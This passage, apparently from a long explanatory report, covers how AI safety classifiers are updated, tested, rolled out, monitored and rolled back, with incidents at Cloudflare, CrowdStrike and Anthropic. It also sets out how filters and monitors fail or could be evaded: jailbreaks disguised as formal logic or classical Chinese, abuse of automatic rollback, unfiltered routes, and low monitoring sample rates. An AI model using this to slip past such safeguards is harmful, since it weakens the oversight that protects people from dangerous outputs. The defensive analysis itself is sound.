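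Deng worked out how old labels limit automation. A company audits a random share of its automated decisions and waits for the labels. The software may keep making a type of decision only if the error rate in the audits, plus a margin for chance and an allowance for possible changes since the audited decisions, stays below a limit. In one simulation with public data on online payments, the labels were 15 days old on average, and 85 of 6,643 audited payments were fraudulent. That is 1.3%, or 1.91% with the margin for chance, so automatic approval was just within the 2% limit. An allowance for fraud rising by 0.01 percentage points a day would have added 0.15 points and put the total over the limit.

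Over the whole test, allowing for that small daily rise cut the share of payments that the software could handle from 84% to 71%. Allowing for a rise of 0.05 points a day cut it to 5%. The company has to choose this allowance itself, because it can't tell from old labels how much has changed. Deng proved that without such an assumption, no amount of past evidence can guarantee today's error rate. Every payment approved today could be honest, or every one could be fraudulent, and the history would be the same.

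Deng studied individual decisions, but updating a classifier without human review needs a similar assumption. The assumption may be harder to justify there, because a new version also changes which requests get through.

The speed limit affects some updates more than others. For a confirmed jailbreak, the loop already has a reliable label and needs new ones only for harmless requests, to check that the new version doesn't block too many of them. An update that unblocks requests needs labels for blocked requests, which arrive only as fast as experts can read them. If experts label 200 randomly chosen blocked requests a week and find that about a fifth are harmless, a weekly update could rely on an estimate that the true share is between 15% and 26%. A daily update using only the newest labels would have about 29, and the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 38%.

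## How can a worse classifier pass its automatic tests?

In the spring of 2026, Sangfor updated its filter to recognise false claims about which country a territory belongs to. The new version passed its release gate easily, scoring 98.98 on the new threat and losing about half a point on the only earlier one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* also gives each version's score on 500 attacks written as formal logic. Those scores imply that the previous version caught 321 of the attacks and the updated version caught 274. The filter continued to catch fewer than 321 until the sixth update, which dealt with attacks of this kind.

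A silent regression is a loss of quality that raises no error and does not show up in the usual measurements. Ordinary software often crashes or prints an error message when it breaks, but a classifier that has become worse still returns a verdict on every request, in the usual format and at the usual speed. MLSysBook's *ML Operations*, a textbook, uses the contrast between ordinary software and machine learning to explain why machine learning needs its own kind of monitoring.

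### Averages and misleading scores

An average can improve while one group of users gets much worse service. In a hypothetical example, a company tests two versions of a filter on a million harmless requests, 1% of which come from biologists.

| Source of requests | Harmless requests | Blocked by old version | Blocked by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 500 (5%) |
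| Everyone else | 990,000 | 990 (0.1%) | 495 (0.05%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 995 |

The overall false positive rate falls slightly, so a gate that checks only that rate would accept the new version, even though it blocks biologists fifty times as often as the old one.

Biologists had a much worse time than most users when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic admitted its filters were too strict and was trying to cut wrongful blocks of biology research. In a statement to Fortune (2026) about its filter for AI development, the company warned that users might see more false positives "as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats". Anthropic had chosen a wide safety margin, so the complaints don't prove that its tests failed. They do show that people in a heavily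 filtered field can face many wrongful blocks even when the average rate across all users is low.

Separate results for each group would expose the problem, and the groups may not have to be very narrow. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 safety classifiers in eight domains and found that each had its own strong and weak domains. Within a domain, the classifiers ranked fairly consistently across subdomains.

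A gate can also use a metric that doesn't depend on the blocking threshold. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless items score above the threshold.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this effect on linear probes, the kind of classifier that Anthropic uses for its first stage. Shire and Kim set each threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model that the probe reads without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

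In a larger set of comparisons, a check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the rate from the scores of stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of them, but also raised false alarms in about a tenth of the other cases. Setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 1% without new labels. The new threshold corrects only that rate, so a company still needs labelled harmful prompts to find out how many attacks the probe now misses.

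### Tests that are old, leaked or too narrow

Test sets go out of date for the same reasons classifiers do. A set of chatbot questions from 2023 contains no long sessions with coding agents, so a version that wrongly blocks such sessions can still pass. A rule change also makes some labels wrong. After Anthropic relaxed its biology rules, for example, an old test would have counted some correct verdicts as misses. Automated retraining doesn't look for such changes. Brower-Sinning points out in *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* that it usually refits the old model to new data without investigating why the model was doing badly.

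A test is also misleading if its items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. This can easily happen when a company generates a thousand variants of one jailbreak and splits them at random between training and testing. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 got a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, and zero on 200 unfamiliar examples. Leakage may explain only part of the drop, because the detector looks for prompt injections and the unfamiliar examples are plainly worded requests that it may never have been meant to catch. Sangfor sensibly kept the examples it gave to its data-writing models out of its test sets.

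Even a clean test covers only the threats someone included in it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones, many of which gave a professional reason for the request. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored lower overall, but its gap was 6.5 points. The new prompts were also subtler, so part of each gap is probably due to their difficulty rather than the classifiers' familiarity with the public prompts.

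Training a classifier on known threats can make it worse at catching others. The fifth version of Sangfor's classifier at first fell short on role-play attacks, so SESG, its update system, gave it extra corrective training. This raised F1 on all five known threats but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised as equations, which the company hadn't dealt with yet. The automatic tests covered only the five known threats, so they didn't detect the drop. The released version was still slightly better on the disguised requests than its predecessor, so customers missed a possible improvement but kept the protection they already had.

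### When the gate becomes the target

The more often a company reuses the same test, the weaker the evidence from a pass. Suppose each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, independent of the others. If a pipeline keeps retraining until a version passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad versions will pass. The problem is worse if the pipeline has access to the failed test items, because it can train the classifier on them without fixing the weakness they were meant to reveal.

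*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes telling the developer only whether each version passed. The possible sequences of passes and failures then form a tree, and statisticians can make each test strict enough to limit the chance of approving even one bad version. A company can also have a separate team keep a second test set that the pipeline never uses.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

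Comparing only the total number of errors hides changes in which items a classifier gets wrong. Here are two invented versions of a filter, tested on the same 1,000 items:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 |

The old and new versions are both 95% accurate, but they disagree on 60 items. The 30 items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. If the new version has stopped blocking 30 questions about nerve agents and started allowing 30 harmless jokes, it is much worse despite the same accuracy.

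Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in different ways, so a company that sets a limit has to specify which one it means. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early work on the problem, divides the number of negative flips by the total number of items, which gives 3% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items that the old version got right, which gives 3.2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds another measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, which is 60% here.

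Retraining on the same data can cause flips. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. On average, two of these versions disagreed on 8.3% of test comments, and 34% of comments did not get the same verdict from all 35. Conflicts were more common for anti-LGBTQ comments (35%) than for misogynist or misandrist ones (around 30%). Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer flips, because researchers had built several of the datasets to be difficult, and the published model's accuracy on the four datasets ranged from 58% to 83%.

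Upgrades to commercial language models cause flips too. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 900 tasks, 50 times each. They counted a task as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the tasks became reliably worse and 11.3% became reliably better. Xu and Wu chose tests with many tasks that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so easier tests would show less change.

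If a classifier's verdict can vary between runs, a gate should test each item several times. Xu and Wu cite earlier work in which testing each item once missed 42% of real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged items.

Negative flips may be especially common in routine filter updates, which often bring only small improvements. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in language models when the new version was only slightly better overall. It reduces them by training an adapter, a small added component that keeps the new model closer to the old one's correct answers. This cut negative flips by about 41% in one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

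Developers can also train the whole classifier to avoid flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) tried this on text classifiers, and also found that combining several models reduced flips. As *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains, researchers start with a limit on the negative flip rate and approximate that limit by training the new model partly to imitate the old one. But after a rule change, imitation can preserve verdicts that the company wanted to change.

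Another approach is to keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for signs of a likely flip in several language model updates and found none that worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best sign on multiple-choice questions, the task in their study most like a classifier's choice between two labels. A simpler option for a safety filter is to block whatever either version blocks. This prevents all new misses, but it keeps the old version's false positives and adds the new one's, so it would defeat an update meant to unblock harmless requests.

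### How many test items are enough?

If each version gets its own random sample, the number of items needed per version to detect a change from error rate $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two $z$ values depend on how reliable the test has to be. Statisticians often choose 5% significance and 80% power, which means the test finds a difference between two equally good versions 5% of the time and detects a real change of the given size 80% of the time. The $z$ values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared term is about 7.85.

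Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and an update doubles this to 0.10%. Detecting the rise takes about 47,000 harmless examples per version. With 10,000 per version, the test would detect the doubling only about a quarter of the time. Smaller samples are enough when error rates are higher. For example, a test can detect a rise in misses from 2% to 4% with about 1,100 harmful examples per version.

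Testing both versions on the same items usually takes fewer. If only the new version blocks a share $a$ of the harmless items, and only the old version blocks a share $b$, the formula becomes approximately

$$n = 7.85 \cdot \frac{a+b}{(a-b)^2}$$

If the new version makes all the old mistakes plus as many new ones, $a$ is 0.05% and $b$ is zero, and about 15,700 items are enough. If half the old mistakes disappear and new ones bring the total to 0.10%, the number needed rises to about 31,000. If the two versions have no mistakes in common, it is back to 47,000. So flips make it harder to tell whether the overall rate has changed.

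When a filter makes no mistakes on $n$ items, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. This rule of three follows from the formula Deng uses for audits without errors. Sangfor's test for dangerous safety misinformation had 128 harmful items and 56 harmless ones. The third version's F1 of 99.21 is only possible with two misses and no false positives. But with 56 harmless items, the true false positive rate on similar items could be as high as 5.4%. The rule also assumes that future requests resemble the test items, and attackers look for requests that don't.

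### Small losses that add up

SESG's 5-point allowance resets with each version. The table compares the actual scores for the first threat, requests rewritten in classical Chinese, with the lowest that could have passed if every update had used the full allowance.

| Version | Lowest passing F1 | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.65 | 96.65 |
| 2 | 91.65 | 96.11 |
| 3 | 86.65 | 95.56 |
| 4 | 81.65 | 95.23 |
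| 5 | 76.65 | 96.41 |
| 6 | 71.65 | 96.24 |

The filter could have lost 25 points over five further rounds without failing a single comparison. It would then have scored 71.65, slightly worse than the 72.68 it had before Sangfor first fixed the problem. It actually lost only 0.41 points, probably partly because SESG keeps training data from every earlier update. But luck also helped. The score fell three times in a row, and the fifth version had dropped further, to 93.76, before corrective training restored it to 96.41. SESG had started that training because of the shortfall on role-play attacks, not because this score was falling.

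Biostatisticians call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses disease. In their simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that were slightly worse at recognising either sick or healthy patients, and better at recognising the other group by half that amount. When each version had to pass a comparison with only the last approved version, accuracy on both groups fell from about 79% to 72%. When it had to pass a comparison with every earlier approved version, accuracy stayed at about 78%.

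Comparing candidates only with the first version also worked in that simulation, but it failed in another, where the first version was weak and later ones alternately improved and declined. Almost any later version beat the first, so the gate approved many that were worse than the version before them, and final accuracy was 75%. Comparing candidates with all approved versions gave 80%. A company should therefore compare each candidate with both the previous version and a fixed reference, and replace the reference when a later version is clearly better. For Sangfor's first threat, a test against a fixed reference with the same 5-point allowance would have rejected any version below 91.65.

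These comparisons become less reliable when the data change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual statistical methods for controlling errors over many approvals assume stable data. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions where the better version kept changing, one of their strict policies did worse on average than never updating. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

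### A stronger release gate

A company could combine several tests and require a new version to pass all of them. The limits below are examples, since the right ones depend on the harm.

| Test | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed test set | F1 on each known threat within 2 points of the reference version |
| Fresh test set | At most 0.1% of last month's harmless requests blocked |
| Results per group | No language or subject with twice its previous false positive rate |
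| Negative flips | At most 1% of the harmful items that the old version caught |
| Must-pass cases | No failures |

The fixed set lets the company compare classifier versions over time, and the fresh set shows whether they still work on current traffic. People need to label the fresh items, and the company should keep those items out of training until newer ones replace them in the test. The fixed set should include published attacks that haven't yet caused trouble. Attacks written as formal logic were public in 2025, so Sangfor could have tested its second update against them and seen the 7-point drop in F1.

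Each group needs a large enough sample of its own. A company that checks 20 groups at 5% significance will often get at least one false alarm, so it should use a stricter significance level for each group and retest any that fail.

Engineers can choose a realistic limit on flips by retraining the old version with several random seeds and counting how many verdicts change by chance. They should count new misses and new false positives separately, because one new miss on a nerve-agent question can matter more than a hundred wrongly blocked jokes.

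Must-pass cases are individual items that the classifier must never get wrong, such as a jailbreak that once extracted serious weapons information. They should also include harmless items, like the ordinary emails that would have revealed the fault in Microsoft's November 2026 update. Engineers should test new variants of these cases as well, since a classifier can memorise the originals.

Even this gate would miss an attack that nobody has thought of. It would also approve a mistaken rule if the test labels contain the same mistake. Tests made of single messages can't reveal an attack spread over a long conversation, and a failure that affects one request in a million is unlikely to appear in a sample of 47,000. Attackers will also study the new version after its release and look for requests that the tests didn't cover.

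## How are bad updates noticed and reversed after release?

No release gate catches everything, so a company that frequently updates its safety classifier will sometimes release a bad version. The damage depends on how much traffic that version handles and how long the company takes to notice the fault and roll back the update. Companies usually notice within minutes or hours if a filter blocks too much, but they can take months to notice if it blocks too little, as Anthropic did between May 2025 and April 2026.

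### Releasing a version in steps

AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a checklist from Amazon's cloud division, covers several ways to introduce a new model and to return to an old one. For a safety classifier, a company could combine them like this:

1. Run the new version in shadow, without acting on its verdicts. Engineers read a sample of the requests on which it disagrees with the old version.
2. Switch 1% of accounts to the new version, which now blocks real requests.
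3. Wait, and compare those accounts with similar ones that still use the old version.
4. Widen the release to 10%, 50% and finally 100% of accounts, with another wait after each step.
5. Return to the previous version automatically if a measurement crosses a limit that engineers chose beforehand, such as twice the old version's block rate.

Shadow deployment exposes nobody to a fault, but it can't show how people will react, because users don't complain about a block that never took effect and attackers don't adapt to it. In AWS's checklist, a person promotes the new model after a shadow deployment, but promotion can be automatic after an A/B test, in which each version serves part of the traffic and the one with better results wins. Automatic promotion would be risky for a safety classifier if "better results" meant happier users, because a version that blocks less would usually win.

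The company should switch whole accounts, not individual requests, because an attacker could otherwise repeat a request until it reached the weaker version.

The benefit of starting small is easy to calculate. Suppose a service handles a million harmless requests and 500 attempts to use an old jailbreak every hour. A new version wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless requests and no longer recognises the jailbreak. The company notices and rolls it back after one hour.

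| Share of traffic on the new version | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Jailbreak attempts let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 5 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 500 |

Releasing an update to 1% of traffic makes the damage a hundred times smaller if the company notices the fault as quickly as it would at 100%. A subtle fault takes longer to notice at 1% because the evidence builds up more slowly. If an update only doubles the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.10%, the company might need about 47,000 requests on the new version to see the difference, as in the previous section's example. Those requests take nearly five hours to arrive at 1% of traffic and about three minutes at 100%, and the new version makes about 24 extra mistakes in either case. The smaller share does reduce the number of mistakes made after the company notices the fault. If engineers need another hour to investigate and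 roll back, the filter makes five more extra mistakes at 1% of traffic and 500 more at 100%.

A staged rollout provides almost no evidence about rare harms. If a service receives 50 serious requests a week for help with biological weapons and 1% of accounts get the new version first, that version will see about one such request every two weeks. Staging also delays urgent fixes. When an update fixes a jailbreak that attackers already use, the jailbreak still works on the other 99% of accounts while the company waits. The company could release such a fix to everyone at once but apply it only to the topic that the jailbreak targets, so that a fault can't affect other requests.

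Engineers also need to compare new versions with a standing reference version, an older, well-tested version that keeps running in shadow on a sample of traffic through many updates. If the share of blocked requests doubles overnight and the reference version would also have blocked twice as many, the traffic has probably changed, perhaps because of a wave of attacks. If the reference version's block rate hasn't changed, the latest update is the more likely cause. The comparison can also reveal small losses that have added up over several updates. As the reference version ages, it will also disagree with the current one for good reasons, such as a rule change, so people have to read some of the disagreements before deciding which version is wrong.

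### Cloudflare's five-minute updates

On November 18, 2025, an automatically generated file caused many websites to show error pages. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, published an account of the failure the same day. The company uses a machine learning model to give every request a bot score, which customers can use to block bots. The file lists the request features the model uses. Software rebuilt it every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots. That made 288 files a day, far too many for a person to approve.

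At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file began returning duplicate rows, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than the 200 that Cloudflare's traffic software could load. The newer version of that software crashed, so visitors saw errors. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots blocked many real people.

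An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but most traffic didn't recover until 14:30. Diagnosis took up much of that time. The database change was reaching the servers gradually, so some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence. They weren't confident enough about the cause to concentrate on restoring an old file until 13:37.

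They also had to stop the software that made new files, or it could have replaced the good file with another bad one within five minutes. Similarly, a company that rolls back an automatically retrained classifier has to pause the update loop too, or the loop may rebuild and release the same fault.

Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off across the network, stop error reports from using up computing resources, and review how each part of its traffic software handles errors. It didn't list testing each new file on a small part of the network first, which would probably have revealed the crash before most customers were affected. Human sign-off on changes to the bot model wouldn't have helped, because the engineers had changed a database, not the model.

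### CrowdStrike's faulty check

CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and regularly receives new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), an automatic validator approved the rules that crashed Windows computers on July 19, 2024. The validator allowed rules of this type to use 21 inputs, but the software on the computers supplied only 20.

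The mismatch had been there since February. It did no harm at first because earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never read it. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there, so they didn't catch the mismatch. The July rules were the first to require a particular value in that position. When the software tried to read the 21st value, which didn't exist, the computer crashed.

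Several earlier releases of such rules had gone well, and the rule type had passed a stress test, but none of these had used the 21st value, so they provided no evidence about it. A company that decides to trust an automatic pipeline after, say, fifty good updates should ask whether those updates resembled the next one. Fifty updates that each added examples of a known jailbreak provide little evidence about the first update that adds a new language.

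By July 29, about 99% of the Windows computers were back online. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the software check how many values exist before reading one, and wrote tests that require a particular value in every field. It also began releasing new rules in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively wider groups, pausing after each stage to collect data. Customers can choose when and where they receive new rules. CrowdStrike also hired two outside security firms to review its code.

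CrowdStrike gives crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false positives as examples of failures that the rings should catch. A set of rules that missed more attacks would cause none of these, so it could pass through every ring.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and give feedback on them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on any of these conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) cites the report's figures of about 50,000 people with access and around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks weren't good enough to stop someone who wanted to make even known kinds of chemical or biological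 weapons.

This was a configuration gap, not a retraining error. A setting intended only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifier flagged. The gap had existed since Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so nobody had a normal flag count from this traffic to compare with. Shadow deployment and staged rollout wouldn't have revealed the problem, since they compare versions of a classifier and the classifier itself was fine.

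After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on these platforms during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to attack the model. The company found no concerning misuse in the remaining 62, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is reassuring but not conclusive. Constantin notes that Anthropic also thought a malicious person could probably have got a job attacking the model through a vendor. That person's conversations would have looked like part of the job, so they might not have been among the 62.

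In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi shares Anthropic's main worry that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. If someone reported getting past the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers didn't run, rather than a jailbreak. Another case in Anthropic's report supports that worry. Filters meant to remove certain conversations from the company's training data were misconfigured for several model generations, and staff found out only while investigating a new model's odd behaviour.

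Cloudflare's test raised an alarm in three minutes, and Exchange Online's customers soon noticed missing mail. But users of the contractor platforms had nothing to report, because an answered question looked the same whether the filter had judged it harmless or had never run.

### Planted test requests

A company can create the missing signal itself by regularly sending requests that its filter ought to block. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends this, and advises treating the defence as broken as soon as one such request gets through. For a safety classifier, the procedure could look like this:

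1. Specialists write harmful requests in every category that the filter covers, including disguised ones based on known jailbreaks.
2. Software sends them at irregular times by every route that leads to the model, including the public app, the programming interface, contractor platforms and exempt accounts.
3. For each request, it checks that the filter gave the right verdict and that the log contains a record of it.
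4. If either is missing, an alarm goes to a person. The software deletes any harmful answer without showing it to anyone.

The test set should also include harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones. On exempt accounts, the right verdict may be to allow a request that the filter would block on other accounts.

One test request an hour is enough to detect a filter that has stopped running, but detecting a partial failure takes more requests. If an update makes the filter miss 5% of some type of attack, the company needs to send 59 different examples of that type for a 95% chance that at least one gets through. Like the release tests, these examples must stay out of the training data.

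An hourly test on the contractor platforms would have exposed Anthropic's gap on the first day, but the company might not have thought to include them, since it also left them out of its February 2026 risk assessment. A simpler check that doesn't depend on anyone's memory is to have software count the model's answers and the filter's recorded verdicts, and raise an alarm if the totals don't match. On the contractor platforms, it would have found millions of answers and no verdicts.

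The number of flags can also be a warning sign. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags average three or four a day. If the live classifier had used a similar standard, a week without any flags would have been suspicious. This check only works if logging continues when blocking is off, so *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* advises keeping logging and blocking independent.

Planted requests can't reveal an attack that the company doesn't know about. To find such attacks, the company needs a second detector that makes different mistakes from the filter, like the self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues used to find misuse that other methods had missed. How much traffic the second detector covers matters a lot. Anthropic monitors its models' internal use partly by sampling, and according to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind the company's higher risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At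 that rate, about 350 harmful conversations would have to take place before the company had an even chance of sampling one.

### When the filter gives no verdict

A filter can also crash or take too long to respond. The company has to decide in advance whether requests then go through unfiltered (failing open) or get no answer (failing closed).

Both happened during Cloudflare's outage. Its login service failed closed, so users it couldn't authenticate never reached the applications behind it. Its email security service lost one source of sender reputation data and kept running with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on email customers, but missed spam is also harder to notice than an error page.

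Failing closed can weaken security in other ways, because people look for ways around the block. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo the emergency changes. Similarly, someone whose AI coding assistant stops working might switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

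For the most dangerous topics, a safety classifier should still fail closed. Otherwise attackers could cause a failure, perhaps by sending a request so long that the classifier runs out of time. For insults or sexual content, a company might reasonably let requests through for a few minutes and check them later.

When a classifier fails, a company can also block some requests rather than all or none. AWS's checklist includes replacing a failed model with a strong heuristic, which for a safety classifier could be a crude rule that refuses every question about pathogens. A two-stage filter like Anthropic's allows more precision, because if the larger classifier failed, the company could temporarily refuse only the requests that the probe escalated. That would annoy many users, but about 95% of requests would still get an answer.

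The system should distinguish a missing verdict from a real one. When verdicts were missing, Cloudflare's older software gave every request a score of zero and reported no error. In a safety classifier where zero meant "harmless", the same fault would have let everything through while the system appeared to work.

### What a rollback can't restore

Rolling back a bad update reopens any gap the update had closed, so attackers who remember a jailbreak that exploited the gap can use it again. AWS's checklist includes an alternative called "roll through", in which engineers replace the faulty version with the next one. This keeps the gap closed if the next version is ready and better tested, but a rushed fix may add a new fault.

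Attackers might also try to trigger an automatic rollback. If a jump in blocked requests or complaints triggers it, someone with many accounts could send a flood of requests that the new version blocks, complain about each one, and reopen the gap that the update closed. This would be harder if the system alerted a person before undoing a security fix. The system can automatically roll back an update that only unblocks harmless requests, because returning to the stricter version can't open a new gap.

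Sometimes the previous version no longer works. For example, a company that has also replaced the guarded model can't simply restore the old probe. If the classifier labels its own training data, engineers also have to remove the labels that the bad version assigned.

A rollback can't take back answers that people have already read. The company can still search its stored conversations for harmful answers, suspend the accounts that received them and, in serious cases, alert the authorities. How far back it can search depends on how long it keeps conversations. Anthropic was able to check eleven months of contractor conversations because it still had them. It is moving toward keeping data for 30 days for customers of its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is. If a similar gap went unnoticed among those customers for eleven months, Anthropic could check only the last month of conversations.

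## Do human reviewers catch bad updates?

Rolling back a bad classifier can't undo the harmful answers it let through, so it is better for a person to stop the bad version before release. No AI company appears to have published how often its reviewers catch bad updates. Studies of people doing similar work suggest that they miss many bad items when they have to approve a large number and nearly all are fine.

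### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer can't read a retrained classifier the way an engineer reads code. The self-labelled jailbreak detector, for example, is a language model with about three billion weights, and retraining can change all of them slightly. No single weight represents a rule such as "allow questions about nerve agents", so a reviewer couldn't work out from a list of the changes what the new version will block.

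The reviewer can look at test results, samples of the new training data, and requests on which the old and new versions disagree. Reviewing test results adds little if software has already compared them with the release limits. A sample of the training data can reveal a mistaken labeling rule, such as one that marks advice against gambling as harmful. The requests on which the versions disagree are usually the most informative, because they show how the update will affect users.

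A recent update to the safety classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows why reviewers need more than totals. The classifier checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier before and after the update, using attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A reviewer who saw only the better total would have had no reason to look for a pattern in that 2%.

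Reviewers need time to read enough of the changed verdicts to find mistakes. Suppose an update would newly allow 500 requests and block another 500, and 5% of the newly allowed ones are harmful. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each request can read ten of each kind in ten minutes, which gives a 40% chance of seeing at least one harmful request. In an hour the reviewer can read 60 of each kind, which raises the chance to 95%, but they still have to recognise a harmful request when they read it.

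Many approval forms leave out this kind of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving coding agents and linked 31 to uninformative approval prompts. The prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Similarly, a release form that gives only a version number and an F1 score doesn't show the reviewer what the update would change in the classifier's behavior.

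### Approval fatigue

Reviewers pay less attention when nearly everything they see deserves approval, a problem called approval fatigue. Coding agents provide some of the best data on it because they ask for permission so often. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quoted earlier. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe.

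Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for updates. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

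Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that people push back when they have something worth reading. Many of these rejections presumably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a dangerous mistake in the plan. Still, plans describe what will happen and come up less often than permission prompts, and reviews of classifier updates could share both features.

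Code review is closer to approving an update, because the reviewer examines a finished change before it goes into use. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

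Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But the study had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates while it ran. If those updates improved the code, that would justify both more approvals and fewer comments.

Doctors face a similar problem with software that warns them about dangerous drug combinations. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts, and it lists earlier studies with rates between 58% and 96%. Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68% of 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often were appropriate. Some of the 158 inappropriate overrides put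 patients at risk of heart damage. The clinics in this second study had filtered out many unimportant alerts, and their doctors accepted 40% of the rest. Fewer and better alerts may have kept their attention, though the two groups of doctors also differed in other ways.

A reviewer can also trust the automatic tests too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes automation bias, in which people over-trust a system's output, stop forming their own understanding of the task, and fail to notice when the system is wrong. A reviewer who first sees that a classifier update passed its tests may look at the changed verdicts only to confirm that result. It would be safer for the reviewer to judge a sample of requests before seeing the test results or either version's verdicts.

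### Why people miss rare faults

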